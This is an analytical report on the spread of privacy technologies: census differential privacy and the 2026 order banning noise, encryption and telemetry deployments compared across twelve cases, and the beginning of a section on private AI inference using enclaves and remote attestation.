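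Differential privacy does not require this correction, but the Bureau needed it because its existing tabulation software accepted only records of whole people. Abowd and Hawes count this among the Bureau's mistakes, and advise other agencies to design the privacy protection and the publishing system together. In 2023 the Bureau released the noisy counts from before the correction, which let researchers study the two kinds of error separately.

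Both kinds of error are small compared with other census errors in large areas. The Bureau misses some people and counts others twice. In one simulation, the resulting error was 964 people for an average county, compared with 1.8 from the privacy system. For an average block, the two were about equal, at 5.4 people from miscounting and 4.8 from the privacy system.

### Tribes and small towns

Tribal governments had particular reason to worry about early versions of the system. The Navajo Nation covers parts of many counties in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. The software added noise separately to figures for states, counties and tracts, so a figure for the Navajo Nation combined the noise from many pieces.

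The Bureau responded by splitting every state with tribal land into two parts, one with all of that land and one with the rest. In the final settings, it allocated nearly a third of the privacy loss for data on people to making the population totals for these two parts accurate. It also rearranged the software's groups of blocks to follow town boundaries more closely. In its tests, the total population of places with fewer than 250 residents was then off by 1.5 people on average.

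Details about small communities remained less reliable than their population totals. For an average tract, the errors in the 126 counts by race and ethnicity add up to 44 people. A planner can safely ignore the noise in a town's total population, but often not in the count of a small ethnic group.

### The fight over voting districts

Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the April 2021 version by simulating district maps, and published the results in *Science Advances* that year. They found that it undercounted racially or politically mixed areas, and thought that states using such data would probably break the rule that districts must have equal populations. They could also still predict a person's race accurately from their name and address, so the noise seemed to reduce accuracy without protecting anyone.

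The Bureau has a good answer to the last point. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people are White, so anyone can confidently guess that a particular resident is White, even one who never answered the census. Differential privacy does not try to prevent such predictions, just as it does not try to prevent people from inferring that a smoker is at higher risk of lung disease.

Kenny and colleagues were right that the correction undercounted people in diverse areas, and it continued to do so under the final settings. How much this matters for districts is much less certain. *Census TopDown* (2022) examined reconstructed data for Texas and found that the system should not prevent mapmakers from drawing balanced districts or courts from detecting racially divided voting. The Bureau reported that, under the final settings, the number of minority residents in districts close to 50% minority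 changed by only a handful and was as likely to rise as to fall.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, before the data existed, and 16 other states supported it. It argued that the Bureau was legally required to give states true population figures for redistricting, and that false ones would harm its residents. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to stop the Bureau, holding that the challenge was premature because Alabama could not yet show that the figures would harm it. The state dropped the case in September, a few weeks after the figures came out, so no court decided whether the law permits the Bureau to add this kind of noise.

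### Why experts and data users talked past each other

danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy studied the dispute from close by, and in *Differential Perspectives* (2022) they argue that it was about more than the size of the errors. Many data users had treated census figures as facts, although every census misses people, fills in absent answers by estimation and, since 1990, had included swapped records. The Bureau had encouraged this belief by publishing exact-looking numbers with little sign of their uncertainty. Computer scientists saw differential privacy as an improvement because it made the added error measurable and public. To many data users, it looked as though the Bureau was about to corrupt good data.

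The Bureau's account supports this explanation. Abowd and Hawes admit that the Bureau had done a poor job of telling users about the noise in earlier censuses. Users also could not compare the old errors with the new ones. They judged the test versions against the published 2010 figures, and the Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* warned that some of the differences came from the swapping already applied to those figures. The Bureau could not disclose how many, because the effects of swapping were secret.

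Users wanted to know whether the figures for their town would be good enough, but the Bureau presented an ε and a range of averages. When users complained about errors in the November 2020 test, the Bureau's *New DAS Phase* attributed these to the fixed ε used in all the tests so far. That was largely true, but users learned from it that they could get better data by demanding less privacy. boyd and Sarathy conclude that better explanations would not have been enough, because the Bureau and its users needed a new shared understanding of what census data are.

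### Law, the attack or a few officials?

Title 13 gave the Bureau a reason to act, and its officials cited it constantly. In another lawsuit, Abowd (2021) relied on it in *Declaration of John M. Abowd* to withhold state totals of people the Bureau had added to the count by estimation. But the confidentiality rule had been in force since 1954, and the Bureau had used suppression and then swapping under it. The Bureau also kept older methods for many of its surveys after 2020, although the same law covers them. Title 13 therefore cannot explain why the Bureau changed its method for this census, or why it chose differential privacy.

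The demonstrated attack explains more. In 2017 the policy committee saw the results of the reconstruction and decided that the 2020 census needed stronger protection. But the mathematical proof was already 14 years old, and no outsider had attacked the census. The National Institutes of Health responded to a similar discovery within weeks. In 2008, after researchers showed that they could detect one person's DNA in the summary statistics of a genetic study, the agency restricted access to such statistics. The Census Bureau had to find its own weakness before it could respond, so the change also depended on somebody there wanting to look for it.

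Abowd became the Bureau's chief scientist in June 2016, and work on the TopDown Algorithm began that year, before the committee's 2017 decision. He had helped bring differential privacy to OnTheMap, and he brought in others who had worked on it. When the committee decided, it had seen that outsiders could reconstruct records, but the tests that attached names to those records came later. The comparison that best answers the critics appeared in 2023, two years after the redistricting data.

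Most likely, a few scientists with authority inside the Bureau drove the change, and the law and the attack helped them convince their colleagues. Without these scientists, the Bureau would probably have strengthened swapping or published fewer tables. They did not need a vote in Congress, a court ruling or the consent of data users. But because Title 13 still did not require differential privacy, their successors could drop it just as easily. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned it by order.

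## The 2026 order that bans noise in US census statistics

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26 on 4 June 2026, effective the same day. The order bans differential privacy, which was the subject of most complaints about the 2020 census figures, and record swapping, which the Census Bureau had used in the three censuses before 2020. For the 2030 census, the Bureau can use only the kinds of methods it used in 1980.

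### The text of the order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) covers every statistical product that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates GDP, release to the public. It defines three kinds of protection and ranks them:

| Method | Definition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | Preferred for every product |
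| Suppression | Redacting particular values | A last resort, for when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat the product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Adding random values to some entries in a dataset | Forbidden for every product |

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary objective, but it presents no evidence that noise has made the statistics worse.

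One clause bars interpreting the policy to conflict with any law, including Title 13, the census confidentiality law. This clause rarely gives the Bureau grounds to use noise, because Title 13 mostly does not dictate how detailed the tables must be. When the other methods cannot give the protection Title 13 requires, the Bureau can usually obey both the law and the order by publishing less. The order also requires the heads of the two agencies to work with the Department's lawyers on a legal evaluation of each product before its release.

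The Census Bureau's statement of 17 August, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise, although swapping does not obviously fit the order's definition because it exchanges real records and adds no random values to them. A few random methods remain legal. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that, according to Bureau officials at a statistics conference on 2 August, the Bureau may still publish a random sample of records, or round a figure up or down at random, because these methods leave the underlying records intact. Bureau employees may also use noise in research papers that carry a disclaimer.

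### How coarse tables can reveal one firm's figure

Coarsening can fail to protect confidentiality because readers can combine the coarse figures. Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, shows this by extending an example from the economist Nathan Goldschlag, based on County Business Patterns, the Bureau's statistics on firms and jobs by industry and place. If a county has only one brewery, the total number of brewery workers reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn how many people the other employs.

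Now suppose a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Total | Firms it covers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | North Bend's brewery and bottler | 50 |
| B | South Bend's brewery and bottler | 40 |
| C | Both breweries | 65 |
| D | Both bottlers | 25 |

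These four totals do not reveal any firm's figure. North Bend's brewery could have any number of employees from 26 to 49, and the other three firms' numbers could be adjusted to fit.

The county's only publicly owned firms are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. Suppose the Bureau also publishes their total, E, which is 55. Adding C and E counts North Bend's brewery twice, and South Bend's brewery and bottler once each. Subtracting B removes the two South Bend firms:

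C + E − B = 65 + 55 − 40 = 80 = 2 × North Bend's brewery

The brewery therefore has 40 employees. Subtraction gives 10 at North Bend's bottler, 25 at South Bend's brewery and 15 at South Bend's bottler.

The Bureau could prevent this by withholding E or rounding the totals heavily enough. But it would have to find every such combination across all its published tables, and somebody may need the figures it withholds. If it instead added independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each total, the same calculation would give the brewery's staff count with an error whose standard deviation is about 4.3. An outsider could then only estimate the count, but every published total would also be wrong by a few people.

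### Effects on the Bureau's products

The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 census figures remain as published. The Census Bureau expects very different effects on different products:

| Product | Subject | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 census | The whole population | Changed research plans; a trial set of data for public comment in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Income, housing, language and other subjects | Gradual change of methods, complete by 2029 |
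| County Business Patterns | Firms and jobs by industry and place | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Company finances | Return to suppression |
| Most other economic indicators | The national economy | None, because suppression already protects them |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics | Jobs and workers, from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it |

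The figures for drawing voting districts may lose the most detail. Officials at the conference cautioned that the Bureau last published such figures without noise in 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. The officials conceded that the order would prevent the Bureau from publishing some data it had released in the past, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

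The American Community Survey was the first major product to be delayed. Its one-year figures had come out in the first half of September in each of the previous three years. On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date open while it looked for methods that the order allows. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, sent Lutnick a letter of concern from more than 100 organisations, including the National Association of Home Builders, the National Restaurant Association and the audience-measurement company Nielsen.

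The Bureau released the figures on 29 October. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small counts with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or lost data. But one-year figures cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables, so they leave out the small places that are hardest to protect.

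The survey's five-year figures, which combine five years of answers to cover much smaller places, will be a harder test. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that it was working towards a release in January 2027. The January date is weak evidence of another delay, because a government shutdown had already pushed the previous set back to 29 January 2026, according to the Bureau's *Update to Census Data Releases*. Only one of the five years in the new set falls under the order. The full effect on small places will not appear until the set ending in 2029, the first with no noise in any year.

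### The case for the order

The Bureau's leaders say the order will make official figures more accurate and more trusted. At the conference they argued that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a matter of policy, in which the Department has now put accuracy first. Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, report that the officials offered anecdotes but no research to support this.

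The complaint about accuracy has some basis. The 2020 system could show residents on blocks where nobody lived, which gives a mayor reason to doubt the rest of the table. But the Department could instead have told the Bureau to fix the software's correction of negative counts, which caused much of this error. It could also have ordered a larger ε or a return to swapping.

The permitted methods aren't always more accurate than noise, either. Rounding a count to the nearest 10 causes errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9, roughly twice that of the simple noise for ε = 1. However, rounding guarantees that no count is off by more than 5, and it is much easier to explain.

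Some supporters of the order also object to what differential privacy conceals. One is the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, who now runs the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In a passage quoted by Dwork, the group argued that even if the census asked about citizenship, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" under differential privacy. Taken literally, the group is objecting to confidentiality itself, because Title 13 protects each person's answers whatever method the Bureau uses. If the group meant the number of citizens in a voting district, noise would make little difference, since a district has far more people than a block.

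Dwork concludes that political interest drove the order. Bureau officials denied that the order had a political aim but said Vought's office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. Jarosz and colleagues add that leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to remove race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the form. Asking fewer questions would make the remaining answers easier to protect but would not make any statistic more accurate. A political motive is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

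### The case against it

The order leaves the Bureau's legal duty unchanged. George Cook, its acting director, told the conference that Title 13 still forbids publishing anything that would let outsiders identify people, including by reconstructing records from tables. The Bureau must therefore prevent the reconstruction attack it demonstrated on its own 2010 data without using the method that had worked best against that attack. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise does not remove the trade-off between privacy and useful data. The Bureau will have to publish less, protect people less well, or both.

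Publishing less data would hurt small places most. The Bureau's tests for 2020 showed that a return to its 1980 suppression rules could remove most of the block tables used for redistricting. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) is also worried about whole counties. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. A school district in one of them that needs a count of five-year-olds might get only a figure for ages five to nine.

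Researchers can apply to use the unpublished records in secure data centres, but a small county may not have the staff or money to do so. APDU objects that the executive branch would then have information that the public and many state and local officials could not see.

Opponents also object to how the Department adopted the order. In *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), Georgetown CCF notes that the public had no opportunity to comment and says it knows of no precedent for such an order. Dwork contends that the Department bypassed legally required procedures. Jarosz and colleagues also disapprove of the process, but explain that departmental orders are internal directives, which do not normally require public notice and comment. If they are right, the Department was unwise not to consult the public but probably did not break the law.

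Some people who disliked the 2020 system also oppose the ban. APDU's examples include Jan Vink, who had criticised the use of differential privacy in the 2020 census, and a group of census users in Minnesota. IPUMS, the University of Minnesota data project founded by Steven Ruggles, a leading critic of the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, also signed the Census Project's letter. The signatories ask for a timely release but do not demand that the Department withdraw the order, so the letter is weaker evidence of opposition to the ban itself. The order also bans swapping, so it does not allow the return to the Bureau's 2010 methods that some critics wanted.

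### Why one order could undo it

Opponents of noise had already challenged it in court. After Alabama's failed challenge in 2021, two Republican youth groups in Florida, their presidents and the congressman Byron Donalds sued the Commerce Department. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) accused the Bureau of having "counted imaginary people". The plaintiffs claimed that differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates for group housing had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. Differential privacy cannot have done so, because the Bureau added no noise to the states' total populations.

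A three-judge panel dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaint again, and by March it challenged a wider set of methods for filling in missing answers, according to *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026).

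Lutnick did not need a court ruling or a vote in Congress to then ban noise. The order rests on general laws that let the head of a department manage its business. The same freedom had let a few officials lower in the department introduce differential privacy. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote a letter questioning the evidence for the order and the lack of consultation. By early December, no lawsuit seems to have challenged the order itself.

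Noise also had few defenders among the people it protected. Its drawbacks were easy to see, since people in a town could compare the published figures with what they knew about their own streets. The people it kept from being identified had no way of knowing that they had been at risk. Instagram's encrypted chats had been easy to remove partly because few people had turned them on. The census protected everyone automatically, but this also left no group of users who would miss the protection.

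Noise benefited data users because it let the Bureau publish detailed tables that it would otherwise have had to withhold. But few of them recognized this benefit while the Bureau was publishing the tables with noise. Businesses and local governments protested in large numbers only when the order delayed data they were waiting for, and the October release removed that immediate complaint.

Noise has survived for now in the Bureau's job statistics, the one product where outsiders had made it a condition. These statistics depend on unemployment insurance records that belong to the states, and the Bureau's agreements with 12 states require noise. These states had a contract and data that the Bureau needed, while people who answer the census have no contract and must respond by law. The Bureau is continuing to use noise in the job statistics until the agreements change, but it can try to renegotiate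 them, so the protection may be temporary.

A later Secretary could revoke the order as easily as Lutnick issued it, but might do so too late for the next census. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, and the Bureau must deliver the redistricting figures by April 2031. The Bureau took about five years to develop and use the 2020 system. Much of that work would not need repeating, but the Bureau would have only a little over two years to update the system, test it and persuade data users to accept it again.

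## Which forces mattered: the cases compared

Researchers and campaigners disagree about why privacy technologies spread. New America's *Key Lessons* credits crises, a large company that moves first, persistent advocates, scorecards, technical standards and helpful tools. Gupta (2017), in *The Market's Law of Privacy*, considers a well-placed company the most important factor. Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, thought only regulation was strong enough to overcome companies' desire for personal data. Comparing twelve deployments is one way to test these explanations.

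| Case | Who decided | Who paid | What users had to do | Trigger | Gatekeeper | Role of law | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS on large sites, 2010–14 | Site owners | Site owners | Nothing | Cheaper encryption, Firesheep, NSA stories | None | Almost none | Yes |
| HTTPS on smaller sites, from 2015 | Hosts and site owners | Let's Encrypt's sponsors, hosts, owners | Nothing | Free certificates, browser warnings | Browser makers | Covered US federal sites only | Yes |
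| Encrypted email (PGP), from 1991 | Each user | Each user, in effort | Manage keys | None | None | Export controls hindered it at first | Never spread |
| iMessage, 2011 | Apple | Apple | Nothing | A new product | None | None | Yes |
| WhatsApp, 2014–16 | Its founders, then Facebook | WhatsApp, with help from US public money | Nothing | A proposal from Signal's developer | None | Brazilian judges blocked the app | Yes |
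| Messenger, 2023 | Meta | Meta | Set up a way to recover chats | Zuckerberg's 2019 promise | None | A proposed EU law threatened it | So far |
| Instagram's encrypted chats | Meta | Meta | Turn it on for each chat | Unclear | None | Child-safety pressure | No, Meta removed them in 2026 |
| Texts between iPhones and Android phones, 2026 | Apple, Google and carriers | The same companies | Update the phone | Apple's adoption of RCS | Carriers | China may have pushed RCS, but not its encryption | Too early to tell |
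| Encrypted iCloud backups in Britain | Apple | Users, who risk losing data | Turn it on and keep a recovery key | Unclear | None | A secret order | No, Apple withdrew the option in 2025 |
| Noisy telemetry, 2014–16 | Google and Apple | The same companies, in accuracy | Agree to share data | Data they had hesitated to collect | None | None | At Apple, yes |
| Privacy Sandbox, 2019–25 | Google, then advertising companies | Google and advertising companies | Nothing | A deadline for removing cookies | Google | A competition inquiry slowed it | Mostly not |
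| Noise in the 2020 census | A few officials | Users of the statistics | Nothing | The Bureau's attack on its own data | None | Confidentiality law supported it; a 2026 order banned it | Not for new products |

Every deployment that reached a mass audience and lasted required little or no effort from users. The Privacy Sandbox and the census also required little or none, so making protection effortless was not enough.

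### Crises and first movers

New America studied web encryption, two-factor authentication and transparency reports. Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Transparency reports state how many government requests for user data a company receives. *Key Lessons* concludes that each practice "needed an initial crisis", and that in all three cases the crisis involved China.

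Transparency reports fit this theory best. According to New America's *Case Study #3*, Google published the first in 2010, and only a handful of companies had followed by the summer of 2013. Within a year of the first Snowden story, almost all the major online services were publishing them, and phone and cable companies had begun to do so. A company can publish such a report cheaply and without anyone's help. But legal changes were another force at the time, letting companies release figures on national security requests that they had previously had to keep secret.

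Two-factor authentication fits less well. In August 2012, hackers took over the technology journalist Mat Honan's accounts and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. Gupta reports that nearly a quarter of a million Google users turned on two-factor authentication within two days. But Google had hundreds of millions of users, and a 2015 study estimated that only 6.4% had turned it on. New America's *Case Study #2* concedes that many people ignored the option because it was less convenient than a password alone.

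A crisis can also lead people to work around the problem. The internet's old addressing system, IPv4, ran short of addresses. CircleID's *Technology Adoption in the Internet* (2020) concludes that the shortage did not drive adoption of IPv4's replacement, IPv6, because network operators became expert at stretching the old supply.

Apple launched iMessage and Google added noise to its telemetry without any obvious crisis. A crisis seems to speed deployment most when it embarrasses a few companies that can each fix the problem alone, as it did with Yahoo's webmail. It has much less effect when millions of people must act, which is why the Snowden stories did not lead to wide adoption of encrypted email.

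Google was the first mover in all three of New America's cases, and New America discloses that Google is one of its funders. A first mover shows rivals that something can be done, but they may follow years later or not at all. Yahoo took four years to match Gmail, and Chrome never followed Safari in blocking third-party cookies by default. Gupta finds it striking that the messaging app Viber introduced end-to-end encryption 14 days after WhatsApp completed its rollout. Two weeks is too short to build such a system, so WhatsApp's final announcement could have affected only when Viber launched. WhatsApp's partial rollout, public since 2014, may have prompted the work.

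### User demand and the minority rule

Narayanan rejected the idea that people don't want privacy. He argued that their choices are a poor guide to what they would want if they understood, because they lack information and judge risks badly. Narula (2025) adds that people are often unwilling to pay for privacy, and that services with more data give better results, which draws users to less private services.

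WhatsApp encrypted its chats, and hosting companies moved small sites to HTTPS, without much demand from users. People who did want protection often found it too inconvenient. Tor, which hides people's identities by passing their traffic through several computers, had about 1.7 million users in 2016 despite Snowden's endorsement. It took three to four times as long as other browsers to load a page, which is why Gupta stopped using it. Demand influenced companies more when it came from customers who might leave, such as the foreign clients of American cloud companies after 2013.

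Gupta began with a more hopeful idea from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, that a small group can change a whole market by refusing to compromise. Almost all soft drinks in the United States are kosher, although by Taleb's estimate fewer than 0.3% of residents keep kosher. Those residents refuse other drinks, while everyone else will drink either kind, so it is simplest for producers to make them all kosher. Gupta asked whether a small group that insisted on privacy could have the same effect. He concluded that single companies often do drive adoption, but that they tend to be large or well placed.

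Size is only part of the explanation, because Taleb's rule also requires that the majority lose nothing by going along. HTTPS meets this condition, since an encrypted site works for all visitors, whether or not they care about encryption. Messaging fails it because someone who insists on Signal cannot talk to friends who refuse to install it. The minority also needs leverage. The clearest example of the rule may be the 12 states that have kept noise in the Census Bureau's job statistics, which they could do because the Bureau needs their data.

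### Law

WhatsApp, iMessage and most of the web adopted encryption without a law requiring it, so Narayanan's view that only regulation could succeed was too pessimistic. His prediction has held up better for businesses that profit from personal data, which he was mainly writing about. The Privacy Sandbox, a voluntary attempt to change such a business, failed.

Laws had the most effect when they named a technology and a responsible body. The White House's order moved federal sites to HTTPS, while general duties of confidentiality or "privacy by design" left organisations to choose their own methods. Specific government orders can also end deployments. They caused two of the four full or partial withdrawals: Apple's encrypted backups in Britain and noise in new census products.

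Laws can also encourage a technology without requiring it. Narayanan points to rules that excuse a company from announcing a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies get no similar benefit for using technologies that limit what they themselves can learn.

Gupta also describes how law could make the last companies in an industry adopt a protection. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices, and in 2015 an appeals court confirmed that these can include poor data security. Gupta reasons that once most of an industry uses a protection, the Commission could treat its absence as unfair. That would go well beyond the 2015 case, in which the hotel company Wyndham had no firewall and hackers had broken in three times.

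### Gatekeepers, cost and the wish to keep data

Google, a gatekeeper through Chrome, helped move the web to HTTPS but could not make the Privacy Sandbox succeed. WhatsApp and iMessage needed no gatekeeper to deploy end-to-end encryption, because their owners already controlled the whole system.

Gupta overestimated this power. He concluded that once a major company makes a privacy standard dominant, the cost to other firms does not seem to affect its spread. Yet under the same browser warnings, HTTPS was much rarer among small sites at GoDaddy, which usually charged extra for it, than at Cloudflare. He also predicted that certificates confirming a company's legal identity, which Chrome then displayed prominently, would dominate within a couple of years. Instead, free certificates from Let's Encrypt, which checks only that the applicant controls the domain, became the most common.

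A low price was not enough to get PGP or the certificate scheme DANE widely adopted, and Facebook and Netflix moved to HTTPS despite the engineering work it required.

Narayanan considered engineering difficulty the most underrated obstacle. Experts can write a password-protection module once for thousands of developers to reuse, but a privacy-preserving calculation usually has to be designed for one particular application. HTTPS and the Signal protocol were reusable, which helps explain their spread. Differential privacy is much less reusable, and Schneider and colleagues note that OpenDP, a project to provide ready-made tools for it, had no stable release after five years. Narayanan also believed that encryption would fail on consumer devices unless users never saw the handling of keys, and 18 months later WhatsApp announced encryption that worked almost exactly this way.

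The best predictor of resistance in these cases is whether a company had to give up data it was using. Companies that adopted HTTPS, WhatsApp's encryption and noisy telemetry didn't lose any data they relied on, whereas the Privacy Sandbox meant advertising companies would learn less about people.

Two of the Sandbox's own features give further evidence, because websites made far more use of the one that gave them more information. Browsers used to send every website details of a visitor's device and software, which trackers used to recognise people. Chrome reduced what it sent automatically, but the Sandbox included a tool, User-Agent Client Hints, that lets sites request the details, and Chrome grants every request. Beugin and colleagues found the tool in use on 62% of page loads in early 2026. Attribution Reporting, which gave advertisers delayed and noisy reports, peaked at 23%. Both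 features came from the same gatekeeper. Some websites had harmless reasons for using Client Hints, such as blocking automated visitors.

Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, found the same conflict of interest more widely. They studied 257 incidents from American, British and Australian news reports in 2024 in which a technology worked as intended but a loss of privacy harmed someone. Those best placed to prevent the harm had the least incentive to do so. The study excluded data breaches, which companies have more reason to prevent, so it probably overstates how often companies' interests conflict with the public's.

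Messenger does not fit this explanation well, because Meta depends on advertising and still gave up its ability to scan Messenger chats. The census does not fit either, because the Bureau sells no advertising and the opposition came from people outside it who got less accurate data.

### Why a free tool and a warning work better together

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, offer a simple model of such decisions. Each user adopts a technology once its benefit exceeds its cost. A fine for not adopting has the same effect as an extra benefit, and a browser warning works like a fine. If b is the benefit to a site's owner, p the penalty for staying with HTTP and c the cost of HTTPS, the owner switches when

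b + p > c

In a hypothetical group of 100 sites, HTTPS is worth $120 a year to five owners, $80 to ten, $60 to 15, $30 to another 30 and $10 to the remaining 40. HTTPS costs each site $100 a year in fees and labour. A free tool cuts that cost to $50, and a browser warning costs each HTTP site $25 a year in lost visitors.

| Situation | Cost (c) | Penalty (p) | Benefit must exceed | Sites that switch |
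|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 | $0 | $100 | 5 |
| Warning only | $100 | $25 | $75 | 15 |
| Free tool only | $50 | $0 | $50 | 30 |
| Both | $50 | $25 | $25 | 60 |
| Both, with a harsher warning | $50 | $45 | $5 | 100 |

The warning alone adds 10 sites and the free tool alone adds 25, but together they add 55. The difference comes from the 30 owners who value HTTPS at $30. The tool alone leaves them $20 short of switching and the warning alone leaves them $45 short, but the two together are enough to make them switch.

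This result depends on most owners caring little about HTTPS. If most had valued it at $80, either measure alone would have persuaded them to adopt it, and adding the other would have made almost no difference. Real owners seem closer to caring little, since the number of established sites without HTTPS fell much faster once there were browser warnings as well as free certificates.

The model also helps explain why the harsher warning had to wait. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If hardly anyone signs email, Bob cannot reject unsigned messages without losing most of his correspondence. Similarly, when only five sites in 100 use HTTPS, a severe browser warning about the others would interrupt nearly everything users do. Once 60 have switched, the browser can make the warning more severe, as Chrome did in stages.

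HTTPS had an early advantage because browsers already supported it, so the first site to switch could protect its visitors immediately, whereas the first person to install PGP had nobody to exchange encrypted messages with. Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira explain in *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?* that many useful network technologies never spread widely because adopting them isn't worthwhile while few people use them. People often blame this for the slow spread of IPv6 and of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address look-ups against forgery.

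One way around the problem is to start with a group that benefits even if no one else adopts the technology. Ozment and Schechter's example is the fax machine, which companies first bought to connect their own offices. Apple and WhatsApp did something similar by adding encryption to apps they controlled, so no user had to adopt it before others did.

Advertising companies that did not prepare for the Privacy Sandbox would face a penalty only if Google kept its promise to remove third-party cookies. Suppose preparing would cost a company $150,000 and being unprepared would cost it $300,000. If the new tools have no other benefit, the company should prepare only if it thinks the chance that Google will remove the cookies is above 50%. Each postponement reduced that chance, and improving the software could not raise it again.

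### Defaults

In the model, each owner decides whether to adopt HTTPS, but in practice a hosting company can decide for thousands of them. This matters most for owners like the 40 who value HTTPS at $10 and would probably never get around to adopting it.

The effect can be large. Google offered two-factor authentication as an option for years, then began turning it on for users in 2021. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people, and break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. Google enrolled about 600 times as many people this way as signed up in the two days after the attack on Honan.

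Employers can have a similar effect. In a 2014 industry survey that Gupta cites, 37% of organisations used two-factor authentication for most of their employees, who generally had no choice. This is a share of organisations, while the 6.4% for Google is a share of accounts, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

Optional protection usually reached only a minority of users and was easier to withdraw than default protection. Meta and Apple both removed optional encryption but kept encryption that was on by default.

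Making a protection the default does not make it permanent, as the ban on census noise showed. Defaults mainly determine how many people benefit from a decision someone else made for other reasons.

### Few cases, and famous ones

New America's *Getting Internet Companies to Do the Right Thing* looked for patterns among practices that, it acknowledges, "almost all of the major companies implemented". Studying widely adopted practices makes common events look like causes. Hacks and surveillance scandals happen so often that almost any new protection will follow one within a year or two. To find out whether crises matter, one would also have to count those after which nothing changed.

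Adding PGP, Tor, IPv6 and the Privacy Sandbox to the comparison helps, but these are famous, well-documented failures. Companies that considered encrypting a product and decided against it rarely leave a public record. If they usually decided against encryption because they wanted the data, these cases understate how much that motive matters.

The 12 cases are also not independent. Google, Apple or Meta played a major part in ten of them, so one company's management habits could look like a general rule. The forces also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. No browser maker, for example, measured the effect of its warnings by withholding them from a random group of sites.

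The last column of the table depends on the date of the comparison. In December 2024 Instagram still offered encrypted chats, British customers could encrypt their iCloud backups, and the Census Bureau could add noise to new statistics, so all three would have counted as lasting.

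## AI services whose operators cannot read the requests

When someone asks a chatbot about a medical problem, the company's servers can read the question. End-to-end encryption cannot prevent this as it does for a WhatsApp message, because the AI model on those servers has to process the words. Private inference is meant to stop the company from reading the question while the model processes it. Apple launched a large private inference service in 2024, and Google and Meta followed in 2025. All three use it only for selected features, and the operators of the best-known chatbots can still read what most people type.

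### How a phone checks a distant computer

Most of these services run the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor stops everything outside the enclave, including the computer's own operating system, from reading the memory inside it. The user's phone needs proof that it has reached a real enclave running the right software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that the company last updated in October 2026, explains how the phone gets it. Suppose Alice asks WhatsApp to summarise her unread messages:

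1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real copy of WhatsApp without identifying her.
2. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides her internet address from Meta. Meta then cannot steer Alice's request to a machine it has tampered with, because it does not know which request is hers.
3. The phone sends a random number. The machine creates a new pair of keys, and its AMD processor signs a report on the software running there. This is the remote attestation.
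4. The phone checks the report against AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks for a signature from Cloudflare showing that Meta entered this software in a log that Cloudflare keeps.
5. The phone encrypts the messages so that only that machine can decrypt them.
6. The model writes the summary inside the enclave. The machine sends it back encrypted and keeps no copy.

Each part of the signed report blocks a different trick:

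| The report includes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program | Meta could run a version that saves the messages |
| A hash of the machine's new public key | An impostor could pass on a genuine report with a key of its own |
| A hash that covers the phone's random number | A thief could reuse an old report |
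| The version of the processor's built-in software | The machine could have flaws that AMD has already fixed |

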